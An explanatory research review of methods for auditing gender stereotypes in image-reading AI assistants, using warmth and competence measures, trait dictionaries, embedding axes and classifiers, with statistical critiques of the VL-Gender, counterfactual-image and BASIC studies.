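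- **Humble** goes with "modest" and **generous** with "donor", both of which Fraser and colleagues list under high morality. **Greedy** is the opposite of generous.
- **Cruel** goes with "unkind" (low morality) and **creative** with "imaginative" (high ability), two dictionary entries listed in *Artificial Impressions* (2025).
- **Loyal** counts as morality because participants in *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* ranked it, along with honesty, among the traits that matter most when they judge someone's character.
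- **Reliable** and **unreliable** follow Abele and colleagues, who treat reliability as part of morality.
- **Wise** goes with "intelligent", under ability.
- **Arrogant** follows the American polls, which grouped it with ambitious and decisive, so it counts as high assertiveness.
- **Passionate**, **enthusiastic**, **moody** and **irritable** describe feelings. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) treats emotion as a dimension of its own, outside warmth and competence.

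| Facet | Favourable words | Unfavourable words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | friendly | none | 1 |
| Morality | honest, reliable, loyal, generous, humble | dishonest, unreliable, selfish, greedy, cruel | 10 |
| Ability | creative, wise | none | 2 |
| Assertiveness | none | stubborn and arrogant (high), lazy (low) | 3 |
| None of the four | passionate, enthusiastic | moody, irritable | 4 |

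Other people would sort some of these words differently. The rater instructions in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) put generosity under sociability and "selfish" at the low end of sociability. Following them would move three words from one facet of warmth to the other and leave the warmth total at 11. A few words could move to a different dimension. Humble could count as low assertiveness, reliable as ability, and arrogant as low morality. An auditor can check single words in the full dictionary file, documented in *Dictionaries*, or in *Words of Warmth* (2025), which gives human ratings for more than 26,000 English words.

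None of these changes would balance the list, because half of it concerns morality and only one word concerns sociability. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the original dictionary with 85 words for sociability, 120 for morality, 79 for ability and 81 for assertiveness, including high and low words for each.

The gaps in the table matter more than the totals. Both ability words are favourable, so the list can't show whether the models also call one gender stupid more often. The list also has no favourable word for assertiveness, such as "confident" or "decisive". Men's lead in assertiveness is one of the most consistent findings in the human data, but VL-Gender's adjectives can detect it only through the insults "stubborn" and "arrogant".

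### Warmth, valence or both?

Every high-warmth word on the list is favourable and every low-warmth word is unfavourable. The 11 warmth words therefore can't separate a warmth effect from a valence effect, so evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from the other nine words.

If valence alone decided the ranking, all ten unfavourable words would be in the male-leaning half and all ten favourable words in the other half.

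| Words | In the half that valence predicts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (11) | 8 | humble, cruel, dishonest |
| Competence (5) | 4 | wise |
| Emotion (4) | 4 | none |

Valence predicts the position of 16 of the 20 words, and it does better for words outside the warmth dimension than for words within it. The four unfavourable words that lean most towards men are "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable", and the table places none of them under warmth. "Cruel" and "dishonest" are among the coldest words for character, so a pure warmth effect should have put them among the most male-leaning words, but they are not in the male-leaning half.

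"Lazy" is a useful test because it doesn't describe a person's intentions towards others. It is also the low end of assertiveness, so a model that only associated men with assertiveness would attribute it to women. The word tended to be attributed to men instead, as expected if valence matters and negative traits are linked with men.

Valence doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Girrbach and colleagues looked up ratings of how pleasant people find each word, from 0 to 1, and saw no clear relation between these scores and the size of the gaps. "Selfish" has the lowest score (0.061) but isn't among the five most male-leaning words, while the milder "moody" (0.245) is. The favourable words show a hint of a relation, since the two with the lowest scores, "humble" (0.867) and "wise" (0.878), both lean towards men. But "enthusiastic" comes next, at 0.885, and leans strongly towards women.

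A second list in the study gives more evidence. Girrbach and colleagues worried that their unfavourable words might simply be words that people use more often about men. They therefore took 24 adjectives from a study of English text that had measured which words occur more often with female nouns and which with male ones. Eight of the 24 went consistently to women and ten to men:

- **to women:** pleasant, gentle, charming, romantic, courteous, chaste, virtuous, brave
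- **to men:** sullen, weird, notorious, awful, powerful, brutal, dumb, unfaithful, rebellious, wicked

The four words that leaned most towards men (sullen, weird, notorious and awful) are words English writers use more often about women, so the models were not just repeating common pairings of adjectives and nouns.

Three words on this list help separate the explanations. "Dumb" is an insult about ability, unrelated to warmth, and it went to men, which suggests a valence effect. "Brave" is favourable and assertive, and it went to women, which also fits valence better than the stereotype of the assertive man. "Powerful" is the only favourable word among the ten that went to men, so power seems to have outweighed valence for that word.

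Both effects are probably present. The models tend to describe women's faces with pleasant words in general, and human data suggest a warmth effect as well, but this list can't measure its size. The result resembles the "women are wonderful" effect, which in people comes mainly from warmth, but in these models the favourable treatment seems to extend beyond warmth. That conclusion depends partly on how "moody" and "irritable" are classified. The dictionary that Fraser and colleagues used puts "surly" under low sociability, and classifying these two words the same way would attribute more of the result to warmth, although "lazy" and "dumb" would still be evidence of a general valence effect.

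### What the share of significant items measures

The bias score has a separate problem, because a significant gap can be very small. With equal numbers of women and men and the same spread of scores in both groups, the t-test computes

t = gap ÷ (s × √(2 ÷ n))

Here *s* is the standard deviation (how widely the scores for individual pictures spread around their average) and *n* is the number of images per gender. Suppose a model gives women an average score of 0.52 on some trait and men 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For one of VL-Gender's image sets, *n* is 500:

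t = 0.02 ÷ (0.08 × √(2 ÷ 500)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.00506 ≈ 3.95

The threshold at the 0.001 level is about 3.30, so the trait counts as biased. The two groups would overlap almost entirely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 57 times in 100. The same gap can pass or fail depending on how many pictures the auditor has:

| Images per gender | t for a gap of 0.02 | Counts as biased? | Smallest gap that would count |
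|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | No | 0.038 |
| 500 | 3.95 | Yes | 0.017 |
| 2,500 | 8.84 | Yes | 0.007 |

A much larger gap can also fail to count. Suppose a model always answers with near certainty and says "yes" for 275 of 500 women and 225 of 500 men. The gap is 0.10, five times as large as before, and a user would notice it in the answers. But scores that are all close to 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so t is only 3.18 and the trait doesn't count. The bias score therefore favours models that answer decisively over models that hedge.

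With 20 traits and a threshold of 0.001, an unbiased model would produce 0.02 false positives on average, so chance findings should be rare. But the test doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) reduced ethnic and gender bias in a text model. Some of the remaining associations were still statistically significant, but the researchers judged the practical impact of such small effects to be negligible.

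Girrbach and colleagues partly guard against trivial results. They report the average gaps as well as the counts. They also repeated the analysis with the models' actual answers instead of the probabilities, and the most biased traits and their order stayed nearly the same. However, their rankings of models are based on the counts.

Those rankings also depend on which words are tested. For example, a hypothetical Model A could have a significant gap on every warmth word and no others, while a hypothetical Model B has one on every competence word and no others.

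| List of 20 words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Gender's traits, as sorted above (11 warmth, 5 competence, 4 neither) | 55% | 25% |
| Balanced list (10 warmth, 10 competence) | 50% | 50% |
| List for a recruiter (4 warmth, 16 competence) | 20% | 80% |

Model A looks more than twice as biased as Model B on the first list and a quarter as biased on the last, although neither model has changed. Near-duplicates add to the problem. VL-Gender's list includes both "honest" and "dishonest", and both "reliable" and "unreliable", so a single association with honesty can count twice. The score also ignores direction, so a model that gave all ten favourable words to women would get the same score as one that gave five to each gender.

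How biased a model appears in the study depends heavily on which items are tested. BakLLaVA ties for most biased on traits, but on occupations it belongs to one of the two least biased series, with significant gaps on fewer than 40 per cent of the items. LLaVA-1.5-7B, from the same series, has such gaps on 95 per cent of the skills but on fewer than 40 per cent of the occupations. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that gender bias in these models has no single dimension. If so, a ranking on any one list is weak evidence of which model is more biased overall.

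### What a broad list catches

Most of VL-Gender's 81 items are words or phrases that a user might well type. People ask whether someone looks friendly or could do a certain job, but few would ask whether a stranger is "efficacious". A list this broad also turns up associations that nobody predicted. The stereotype content model gives no reason to expect that models would attribute multitasking to women and cleaning to men.

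The emotion words are the best example. Passionate and enthusiastic are among the five traits that lean most towards women, and moody and irritable are among the five that lean most towards men. These are the only four adjectives that fit neither warmth nor competence, so a questionnaire built only on those two dimensions would have left them out. They are also the adjectives a model could most easily infer from a smile or a frown, so these gaps may reflect the sitters' expressions as much as their gender.

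## How is an assistant's answer turned into a warmth score and a competence score?

VL-Gender used questions about one named trait at a time and took the probability of "yes" as the score. To measure warmth and competence, an auditor has to combine several of these answers. Scoring is harder when an assistant describes a person in its own words, because the auditor has to turn a paragraph into a number.

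### Closed questions

Suppose an auditor asks four yes-or-no questions about a portrait, and the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 for friendly, 0.60 for honest, 0.20 for cold and 0.10 for dishonest. A simple warmth score is the average for the high-warmth words minus the average for the low-warmth words:

warmth = (0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 2 − (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50

The competence score works the same way, with words such as "capable" and "incapable". The subtraction corrects for an assistant that agrees with everything. If all four probabilities were 0.90, the warmth score would be 0, whereas using only "friendly" and "honest" would make the sitter look very warm.

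An "unsure" option complicates the scoring. For one portrait the assistant might give "yes" 0.60, "no" 0.30 and "unsure" 0.10, and for another 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The ratio of "yes" to "no" is two to one both times, but the probability of "yes" is three times as high for the first portrait. If an assistant is unsure more often about men, that caution alone can produce a gender gap in the probability of "yes", so the auditor should report the "unsure" rate separately.

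Another kind of closed question makes the assistant choose between opposites, such as "friendly" and "unfriendly". The usual summary is a polarity score:

polarity = (choices of the high word − choices of the low word) ÷ number of questions

If an assistant responds to 40 warmth questions with 26 warm answers, 6 cold answers and 8 refusals, its polarity is (26 − 6) ÷ 40 = 0.50. Dividing by the 32 questions it answered gives 0.63 instead. The choice of denominator matters when refusals depend on who is in the picture, as they can. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, found that GPT-4 Vision refused more than 20 per cent of requests for keywords about obese people, but no more than 2 per cent for people who were young, old or skinny.

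An auditor could also subtract unfavourable choices from favourable ones. This makes no difference to the warmth score, but it can make the competence score wrong. If an assistant called men aggressive, their competence score would fall even though the assistant was attributing assertiveness to them.

Closed questions also fix the topic of the answer in advance. For this reason, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) offered no answer options in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*. Their benchmark, BASIC, uses generated pictures that vary in gender, race and colour, and the only instruction is "Describe this person objectively." The auditor then has to score whatever description the assistant gives.

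### Counting words from a dictionary

The simplest way to score a description is to look up its words in the stereotype dictionaries that Nicolas and Bai built with Fiske. Each word at the high end of a dimension adds 1, each word at the low end subtracts 1, and the auditor divides the total by the length of the text:

score = (high words − low words) ÷ all words

The description "The woman looks friendly and confident. She seems kind and capable but slightly shy." has 14 words. "Friendly" and "kind" are high-warmth words and "shy" is a low-warmth word, so the warmth score is (2 − 1) ÷ 14 = 0.07. "Confident" and "capable" are high-competence words, so the competence score is 2 ÷ 14 = 0.14.

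Howard and colleagues applied the same dictionaries to assistants' answers but counted words for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence separately. Separate counts distinguish a text with three warm words and three cold ones from a text with neither, whereas subtraction would give both the same score.

The word lists contain 458 high and 1,791 low words for morality, but 590 high and 298 low words for ability. An accidental match may therefore be more likely to make someone look immoral than moral, and able than unable.

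A more serious problem is that a count ignores how words combine. "Not friendly" gets the same score as "friendly". *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022) gives two real examples. A sentence calling people "poorly educated" got a positive competence score because of "educated". Another sentence, which said that a man looked like an evil scientist, was scored as warm because the dictionary lists "like" as a sociable word. Descriptions of pictures can cause further errors, since "warm lighting" and "a cold background" both contain sociability words.

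The same researchers measured the effect of negation with pairs of sentences such as "These people are always friendly" and "These people are never friendly". One of their methods averaged the numerical representations of the individual words, which also ignores how the words combine. It classified 90.2 per cent of the plain sentences correctly and 9.8 per cent of the negated ones. These figures add up to 100, as expected of a method that gives both sentences in a pair the same answer. A model that represented the whole sentence classified about 95 per cent of each kind correctly.

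One comparison of dictionary counts with a whole-sentence method used stereotypes that crowd workers had written about 22 groups. Each method had to assign each group to one of the four combinations of high or low warmth and competence, and earlier surveys supplied the correct answers. Dictionary counts placed 45 per cent of the groups correctly and the whole-sentence method placed 82 per cent. Dictionary counts did worse partly because 60 per cent of the sentences contained no warmth word from the dictionary and 63 per cent contained no competence word.

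The dictionaries had covered far more of people's free descriptions of social groups, but those descriptions were lists of single words. Dictionary counts therefore suit an audit in which the assistant gives five adjectives much better than one in which it writes a paragraph.

### Direction and representativeness

Suppose an assistant gives ten adjectives for a woman and ten for a man, and all of them are high words.

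| | Warmth words | Competence words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Man | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The assistant talks mostly about the woman's character and the man's ability, though it never calls her incompetent or him cold. A recruiter who read the two lists would probably notice the difference.

Two measures separate these aspects. Direction is where the words fall on a dimension, and representativeness is how much of the text concerns that dimension at all:

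direction = (high words − low words) ÷ (high words + low words)

representativeness = (high words + low words) ÷ all words

In the example, direction is 1 for both people on both dimensions, so its gender gap is zero. The gap in representativeness is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 for warmth and 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for competence. Multiplying direction by representativeness gives the dictionary score from the previous section, (high − low) ÷ all words. A gap in that score can therefore come from direction or representativeness, and the score alone doesn't show which.

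Americans rate nurses and doctors about equally high on scales of warmth and competence. But when they list characteristics freely, they mostly use warmth words for nurses and competence words for doctors.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, tested whether language models show the same split. They used 1,366 terms for 87 social categories, such as "nurses" and "welfare recipients". They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for 50 single words that most Americans would think describe each group, then scored the words with the dictionaries. A second model, SBERT, doesn't generate answers, so they took the 50 words whose representations were closest to each term's.

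How separate direction and representativeness are depends on the material. When the researchers used group names, direction accounted for only 5.1 per cent of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6.3 per cent for competence in ChatGPT's answers. The figures for SBERT were 3.8 and 3.3 per cent. These calculations allowed for the possibility that extreme groups, high or low, attract more words of the relevant kind. When the researchers used surnames instead, the figures for ChatGPT rose to 36.6 per cent for warmth and 26.5 per cent for competence.

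ChatGPT's competence words were about equally positive for engineers and musicians (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations), but a much larger share of the words about engineers concerned competence (1.36). The contrast is less clear for women and men. Warmth was more representative of women (1.40, p = 0.010), and Nicolas and Caliskan describe the two groups as similar in direction. But the difference in direction was large (1.00) and only just missed significance (p = 0.056), so it is unsafe to conclude that ChatGPT differed only in how much it talked about warmth.

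The models' scores also correlated with those of 1,790 Americans who listed four characteristics for some of the same groups. ChatGPT's correlations for direction were .35 for warmth and .50 for competence, and its correlations for representativeness were .44 for warmth and .50 for competence. SBERT's were lower, from .12 to .39. Both models worked from text alone.

Closed questions can't measure representativeness, because the auditor chooses how many questions concern each dimension. An audit that used only closed questions would miss the assistant in the table.

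### Scoring a whole text on an axis

Scoring the whole text at once avoids the need for exact word matches. A model first turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The auditor needs a direction that stands for warmth. In 2021 Fraser and colleagues built one from opposites:

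warmth axis = average embedding of warm words − average embedding of cold words

They built a competence axis in the same way and tested both axes on 3,159 words from the expanded dictionaries that were not used to build them. The best embedding model put 85.0 per cent of the warmth words and 85.8 per cent of the competence words on the correct side. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) used a close variant with 15 matched pairs per dimension, such as "able" and "unable", but to remove bias from embeddings rather than to score descriptions.

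For BASIC, Choi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of favourable words only, such as "friendly" and "trustworthy" for warmth and "capable" and "intelligent" for competence, and didn't use their opposites. This is a problem because "friendly" and "unfriendly" both describe how a person treats others and appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings tend to be close.

A made-up embedding with two numbers shows the consequence. The first number measures how much a word concerns sociability, and the second measures whether the word is positive or negative about it.

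| Word | Embedding | Score on favourable-only axis | Score on contrast axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| unfriendly | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.66 | −0.40 |
| tall | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.09 | 0.00 |

On the favourable-only axis, "unfriendly" scores much warmer than "tall" because, in the previous section's terms, that axis mixes representativeness with direction. The contrast axis mostly measures direction because its subtraction removes what the opposites share.

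Contrast axes are less accurate for some facets than for others. Schuster and colleagues built them inside twelve language models and tested them on the expanded dictionaries. In Llama-3-8B, the morality axis classified 87 per cent of the words correctly, but the sociability axis classified only 66 per cent correctly. Sociability was also the hardest of the four facets to classify in most of the other models. This is a problem for an audit of photographs, where a smile may matter a great deal.

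The researchers also found that zero is not always the midpoint. In the small model GPT-Neo-125M, the competence axis was only 33 per cent accurate, worse than guessing. When they moved the dividing line from zero to the average score, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. It is therefore safer for an auditor to compare scores for women and men than to read a negative score as "incompetent".

A combined competence axis also mixes ability with assertiveness. In the 2021 study, Arabs fell on the competent side of the axis, although surveys had placed them on the incompetent side. Fraser and colleagues suspect the cause was words such as "violent" and "dangerous", which imply the power to act.

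### When the two axes overlap

A text's similarity to the warmth axis and its similarity to the competence axis will usually overlap, because the axes are not at right angles. BASIC corrects for this by treating the text's embedding as a mixture:

text = *a* × warmth axis + *b* × competence axis + everything else

Here *a* is the warmth score and *b* is the competence score. Write *w* and *c* for the text's similarities to the two axes, and *d* for the similarity between the axes. Both axes have length 1, and "everything else" is unrelated to either, so multiplying the equation by each axis in turn gives

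*w* = *a* + *d* × *b*

*c* = *d* × *a* + *b*

Solving the pair gives the scores that Choi and colleagues use:

*a* = (*w* − *d* × *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*²)

*b* = (*c* − *d* × *w*) ÷ (1 − *d*²)

The algebra is correct, but the result is easy to misread. The warmth score is what remains of a text's similarity to warmth after subtracting the part that its similarity to competence would predict. As an example with invented numbers, let *d* be 0.6, so that 1 − *d*² is 0.64.

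| | *w* | *c* | Warmth score | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.34 | 0.50 | (0.34 − 0.30) ÷ 0.64 = 0.063 | (0.50 − 0.204) ÷ 0.64 = 0.463 |
| Text B | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.30 − 0.24) ÷ 0.64 = 0.094 | (0.40 − 0.18) ÷ 0.64 = 0.344 |

Text A is closer than text B to both axes but gets a lower warmth score. If an assistant wrote A about women and B about men, the audit would report that the assistant describes women as more competent and less warm, even though its description of women is closer to the warmth words.

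The effect grows quickly as the axes get closer. Suppose one text is 0.10 more similar to competence than another and exactly as similar to warmth. Its warmth score is lower by *d* × 0.10 ÷ (1 − *d*²):

| *d* | Change in warmth score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 |

Choi and colleagues don't give *d* in their main text. Nicolas and Bai measured something similar with a different embedding model, and found a similarity of .896 between the average of all their warmth words and the average of all their competence words. BASIC's figure could be quite different, because Nicolas and Bai's lists included words for low warmth and competence as well as high. But words for describing people tend to lie close together in embedding space, so a *d* well above zero would not be surprising.

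The formula can create an opposition between warmth and competence that isn't in the descriptions themselves. If descriptions differed only by random noise, spread evenly in every direction, their two scores would correlate at −*d*, or −0.6 in the example. In six of the eight assistants that Choi and colleagues tested, the gender gaps on warmth and competence are both significant and have opposite signs. That might be a real mixed stereotype, but the formula would tend to produce the same pattern when the axes overlap this way. Publishing *d* and the plain similarities *w* and *c* next to the scores would help to distinguish a real stereotype from an effect of the formula.

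Switching to contrast axes doesn't by itself remove this problem, because the Fraser studies solve for the scores in the same way. In the 2022 study, Fraser and colleagues noticed that their warmth and competence sentences were negatively correlated, so they changed the sentences that define the axes. Each new sentence contained one word for each dimension, such as "smart and friendly" or "stupid and cruel", which gave it a known value on both. They then rotated the result by 45 degrees to recover the usual axes. With their best model, this raised the share of two-adjective sentences placed in the right combination of warmth and competence from 77.7 to 84.4 per cent.

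They also compared that model's scores with human ratings of 235 adjectives. The correlations were .87 for warmth and .86 for competence, about as high as the agreement between any two raters. The raters were the three researchers, so ordinary readers might agree less.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have rated. The sentence-level dataset in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* contains 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a target, such as women, religious people or a named politician. Four to seven people rated each pair from −3 to +3 on trust, sociability and competence. Trust represents the morality side of warmth.

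The raters pick up meanings that a word list would miss. In one post, the writer asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can go on "for the grown ups only". The post contains no word for stupidity, but the raters gave religious people −3 on competence.

| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two random halves of the raters | .76 | .68 | .56 |
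| Agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | .60 | .50 | .30 |
| Two raters agree on low, neutral or high | 62.8% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Best model, low, neutral or high | 86% (GPT-4o) | 83% (GPT-5.2) | 74% (BERTweet) |
| Best model, all seven levels | 43% (GPT-4o) | 46% (BERTweet) | 36% (BERTweet) |

The human and model scores on the three-level task are not directly comparable, although the models' are higher. The human row compares one person with another, whereas the model row compares a model with the average of several people, which is steadier. The posts are also mostly hostile, so always answering "low" would be right for about 58 per cent of the pairs on trust, 62 per cent on sociability and 47 per cent on competence.

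The researchers trained BERTweet, a small model, on part of the dataset, while the GPT models worked from instructions. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Giving the models rated examples often made them worse, apparently because they started reacting to surface features such as capital letters and exclamation marks.

Competence is the hardest dimension for both people and models to score, and in a gender audit it is also the dimension with the least settled human evidence. An assistant's description of a photograph is much blander than a political tweet. It contains less sarcasm that could mislead the classifier, but it also provides less information, so accuracy may be higher or lower than these figures.

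Mistakes by the classifier change the gender gap. Suppose it sorts descriptions into "competent" and "not competent" and gets 20 per cent of each kind wrong:

measured share = 0.20 + 0.60 × true share

Classifier errors can make a true gap of 0.10 between women and men appear as 0.06. The gap only looks smaller if the error rates are the same for both genders, but a classifier that misses competence more often in descriptions of women can create a gap where there is none.

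The dataset also gives a reason to re-examine BASIC's scores. In the human ratings, a post's overall sentiment, or how positive its language is, correlated at .72 with trust, .73 with sociability and .61 with competence. Choi and colleagues found that sentiment correlated at only .189 with their warmth score and .014 with their competence score, which they take as a sign that the scores add something sentiment misses. They may be right, since neutral descriptions vary less in tone than angry posts and would show weaker correlations anyway. But a competence score that hardly changes when the language becomes more flattering might also be a poor measure of competence.

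Some of the words support that suspicion. The competence-related words that BASIC ties to pictures of women include "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty", and those it ties to red pictures include "bright". A compliment on someone's looks, or a remark about the colour of a shirt, could therefore raise a competence score. The dictionaries have a similar flaw, because Schuster and colleagues give "graceful" as an example of high ability.

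### When the scoring model is biased too

Embeddings and classifiers come from language models, which have gender stereotypes of their own. Schuster and colleagues put 100 female and 100 male first names into sentences with no information about character, such as "This is Mary". In ten of the twelve language models tested, the female names scored significantly higher on warmth and the male names significantly higher on competence.

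The same thing could happen to an assistant's descriptions. If it writes "a woman in a blue shirt" about one picture and "a man in a blue shirt" about another, the scoring model may rate the first as warmer, and the audit would attribute the scoring model's stereotype to the assistant. Counting dictionary words mostly avoids this problem, although the dictionary lists "brother" as a sociable word.

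Fraser and colleagues removed the group's name from each sentence before scoring it. An auditor can similarly replace "woman" and "man" with "person", and "she" and "he" with "they". The auditor can also measure how much gendered words affect the scores by scoring every description twice, once as written and once with those words swapped. Only those words change, so any difference in score comes from the scoring model. If that difference is as large as the gender gap in the audit, the gap is not evidence about the assistant.

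## What have audits built on warmth and competence found about gender?

Three large studies have used warmth, competence or their facets to audit assistants that read images. Their findings differ most on warmth, where the human evidence is clearest.

### Competence words in lists of keywords

For *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) collected more than 57 million answers about 171,000 generated pictures of people at work. The paper is a much larger sequel to a study in which Howard and colleagues found that GPT-4 Vision often refused to describe obese people.

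An image generator made sets of counterfactual images by drawing a scene, such as a doctor in a hospital, and then redrawing the person while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. For 5,052 scenes, it made ten versions, one for each combination of two genders and five physical types (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Another 7,936 scenes had twelve versions each, combining the two genders with six ethnic groups.

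Critics of this method argue that nobody can change a person's gender without changing the rest of that person's life. Howard and colleagues reply that they change a picture, not a person. That is a fair answer if the audit only tests how an assistant reacts to pictures and the generator changes nothing else in the picture.

The researchers tested five open models (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma) on all the pictures and GPT-4o on 26,000 of them. To measure competence, they used the prompt "What are 5 keywords that describe the characteristics of this person?" and counted the competence words from the stereotype dictionaries in the responses. They reported no counts for warmth words because the pictures show people at work, where competence seemed more relevant.

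GPT-4o used more competence words for women than for men. Eight occupations and five physical types gave 40 comparisons. Women had the higher count in 34 and the same count in six. The average count was 3.75 for women and 2.60 for men.

Women doing jobs that people associate with men can't fully explain why GPT-4o praises women's ability more than men's. The gap is largest for mechanics, but female florists also got twice the count of male florists.

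The direction of these gaps is safer evidence than their size, which is hard to interpret. The researchers asked for five keywords, but some of GPT-4o's averages reach 8 and some of InstructBLIP's exceed 40. The researchers divided each count by the length of the answer but didn't give a unit, so the figures may be percentages.

InstructBLIP's results depend on what kind of woman or man is in the picture. These are its counts for electricians:

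| Electricians | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 22 | 11 | +11 |
| Old | 41 | 24 | +17 |
| Young | 40 | 23 | +17 |
| Skinny | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Tattooed | 13 | 26 | −13 |

The gap averages only +2.4 over the five rows, but no single row is close to that figure. Most of the other 44 occupations follow the same pattern, with women ahead among obese, old and young people and men ahead among skinny and tattooed people. Similarly, in the 2002 surveys of human raters, housewives and businesswomen differed more from each other than women did from men.

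Averages over all women can also hide stereotypes that point in opposite directions. Howard and colleagues looked for words that a model used at least twice as often for one group as for the others, and had GPT-4 pick out those that might reflect a stereotype. BakLLaVA's words for Asian women included "submissive" and "obedient", which are low in assertiveness. LLaVA-1.5-7B's words for Black women included "bossy", which is high in assertiveness and unflattering. These would partly cancel out in a single assertiveness score for women. In a check against human judgments, people considered 82 per cent of the words GPT-4 picked to be stereotypical or offensive, but GPT-4 picked only 29 per cent of the words that people flagged.

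### Ratings from one to ten

Howard and colleagues also asked the five open models to rate each person as a new employee. The warmth question ran from "cold and anti-social" to "warm and friendly", so it mainly measured sociability. The competence question ran from "stupid and passive" to "competent and assertive", which combines ability with assertiveness. Both questions included the claim that a new study had shown that looks predict the trait, which probably made the models less likely to refuse.

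Averaging the published ratings over the five physical types gives these gender gaps:

| Model | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | +0.42 | +0.05 |
| InstructBLIP | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Four of the five models rated women as warmer, as people do, but the gaps were small for a ten-point scale. Howard and colleagues concluded that most of the ratings did not differ meaningfully between groups, and that obesity was the main exception. BakLLaVA rated skinny men 7.44 for warmth and obese men 3.21, a gap about ten times its gender gap.

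Even that gender gap depends on the obese group, in which BakLLaVA rated women much warmer than men. Without this group, its warmth gap falls from +0.42 to +0.09. In the pictures that vary ethnicity, the gap reverses to −0.28. An auditor who used only one of these two image sets could therefore report, correctly for those pictures, that BakLLaVA rates women as either warmer or colder than men.

The researchers used real photographs to repeat part of their work on toxic language and found similar trends. They did not repeat their work on competence words or ratings this way, so the gender results are based on generated pictures.

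### The reversed pattern in BASIC

Choi and colleagues built BASIC with tighter control over colour. They started with 181 occupations and had GPT-4 suggest five scenes for each. An image generator drew every scene with an Asian man in white clothes against a grey background. The researchers then had it change the person's gender and ethnicity, and after that the colour of the picture. This gave 180 pictures per occupation:

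5 scenes × 2 genders × 6 ethnic groups × 3 colours = 180

They dropped an occupation if any of its 180 pictures failed an automatic check for unsafe content or for a match with its text description. That left 102 occupations and 18,360 pictures. The remaining set may contain fewer occupations with strong gender stereotypes, because a job would have been dropped if the generator had trouble drawing one gender in it. Every picture of a woman was also edited from a picture of a man, and traces of that edit could differ systematically between the genders.

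Eight models received BASIC's one instruction, to describe each picture "objectively". Choi and colleagues then used a paired t-test to compare the warmth, competence and sentiment scores for pictures that matched in everything except gender. They subtracted women's scores from men's. The table below reverses their signs, so a positive number means that women scored higher. A number above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

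| Model | Warmth (t) | Competence (t) | Sentiment (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | −28.65 | +35.93 | +6.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | −23.72 | +20.55 | +3.66 |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | −27.08 | +35.85 | +8.63 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | −35.62 | +20.43 | +8.29 |
| Pixtral, 12B | −17.79 | +39.33 | +15.26 |
| Pixtral Large | −12.09 | +28.01 | +7.89 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | +6.05 | +1.18 | +2.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | −0.71 | +4.51 | +3.30 |

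Women scored higher on competence in all eight models, and the difference was significant in seven. Men scored higher on warmth in six models and women in one, while Qwen 2.5 72B showed no significant difference.

This is close to the opposite of the usual summary of human stereotypes, in which women are warm and men are competent. Choi and colleagues defined competence with six words (competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skilful), and all except "confident" are mainly about ability. Americans who see a difference in ability now tend to favour women, so the models' competence gap agrees with recent polls, although it conflicts with the 2002 surveys. The warmth gap is more surprising because it conflicts with both.

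The t-statistics look enormous partly because BASIC has so many pictures. With *n* matched pairs,

t = (average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences) × √*n*

The 18,360 pictures form 9,180 pairs. Pixtral 12B has the largest competence result, 39.33. Dividing it by √9,180 (about 95.8) gives an average difference of 0.41 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman scores higher in about 66 of 100 pairs. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the average difference is 0.05 standard deviations, or about 52 of 100 pairs.

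The pairs are also not independent, because each scene appears in 18 of them (six ethnic groups times three colours). In the worst case, all 18 would show the same difference, leaving BASIC with only 510 independent comparisons. Every t-statistic would then shrink by a factor of √18, or about 4.2. Qwen's results on warmth and competence would no longer be significant, but the other six models would still have significant gaps on both. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversed pattern, but a flaw in the measurement still could.

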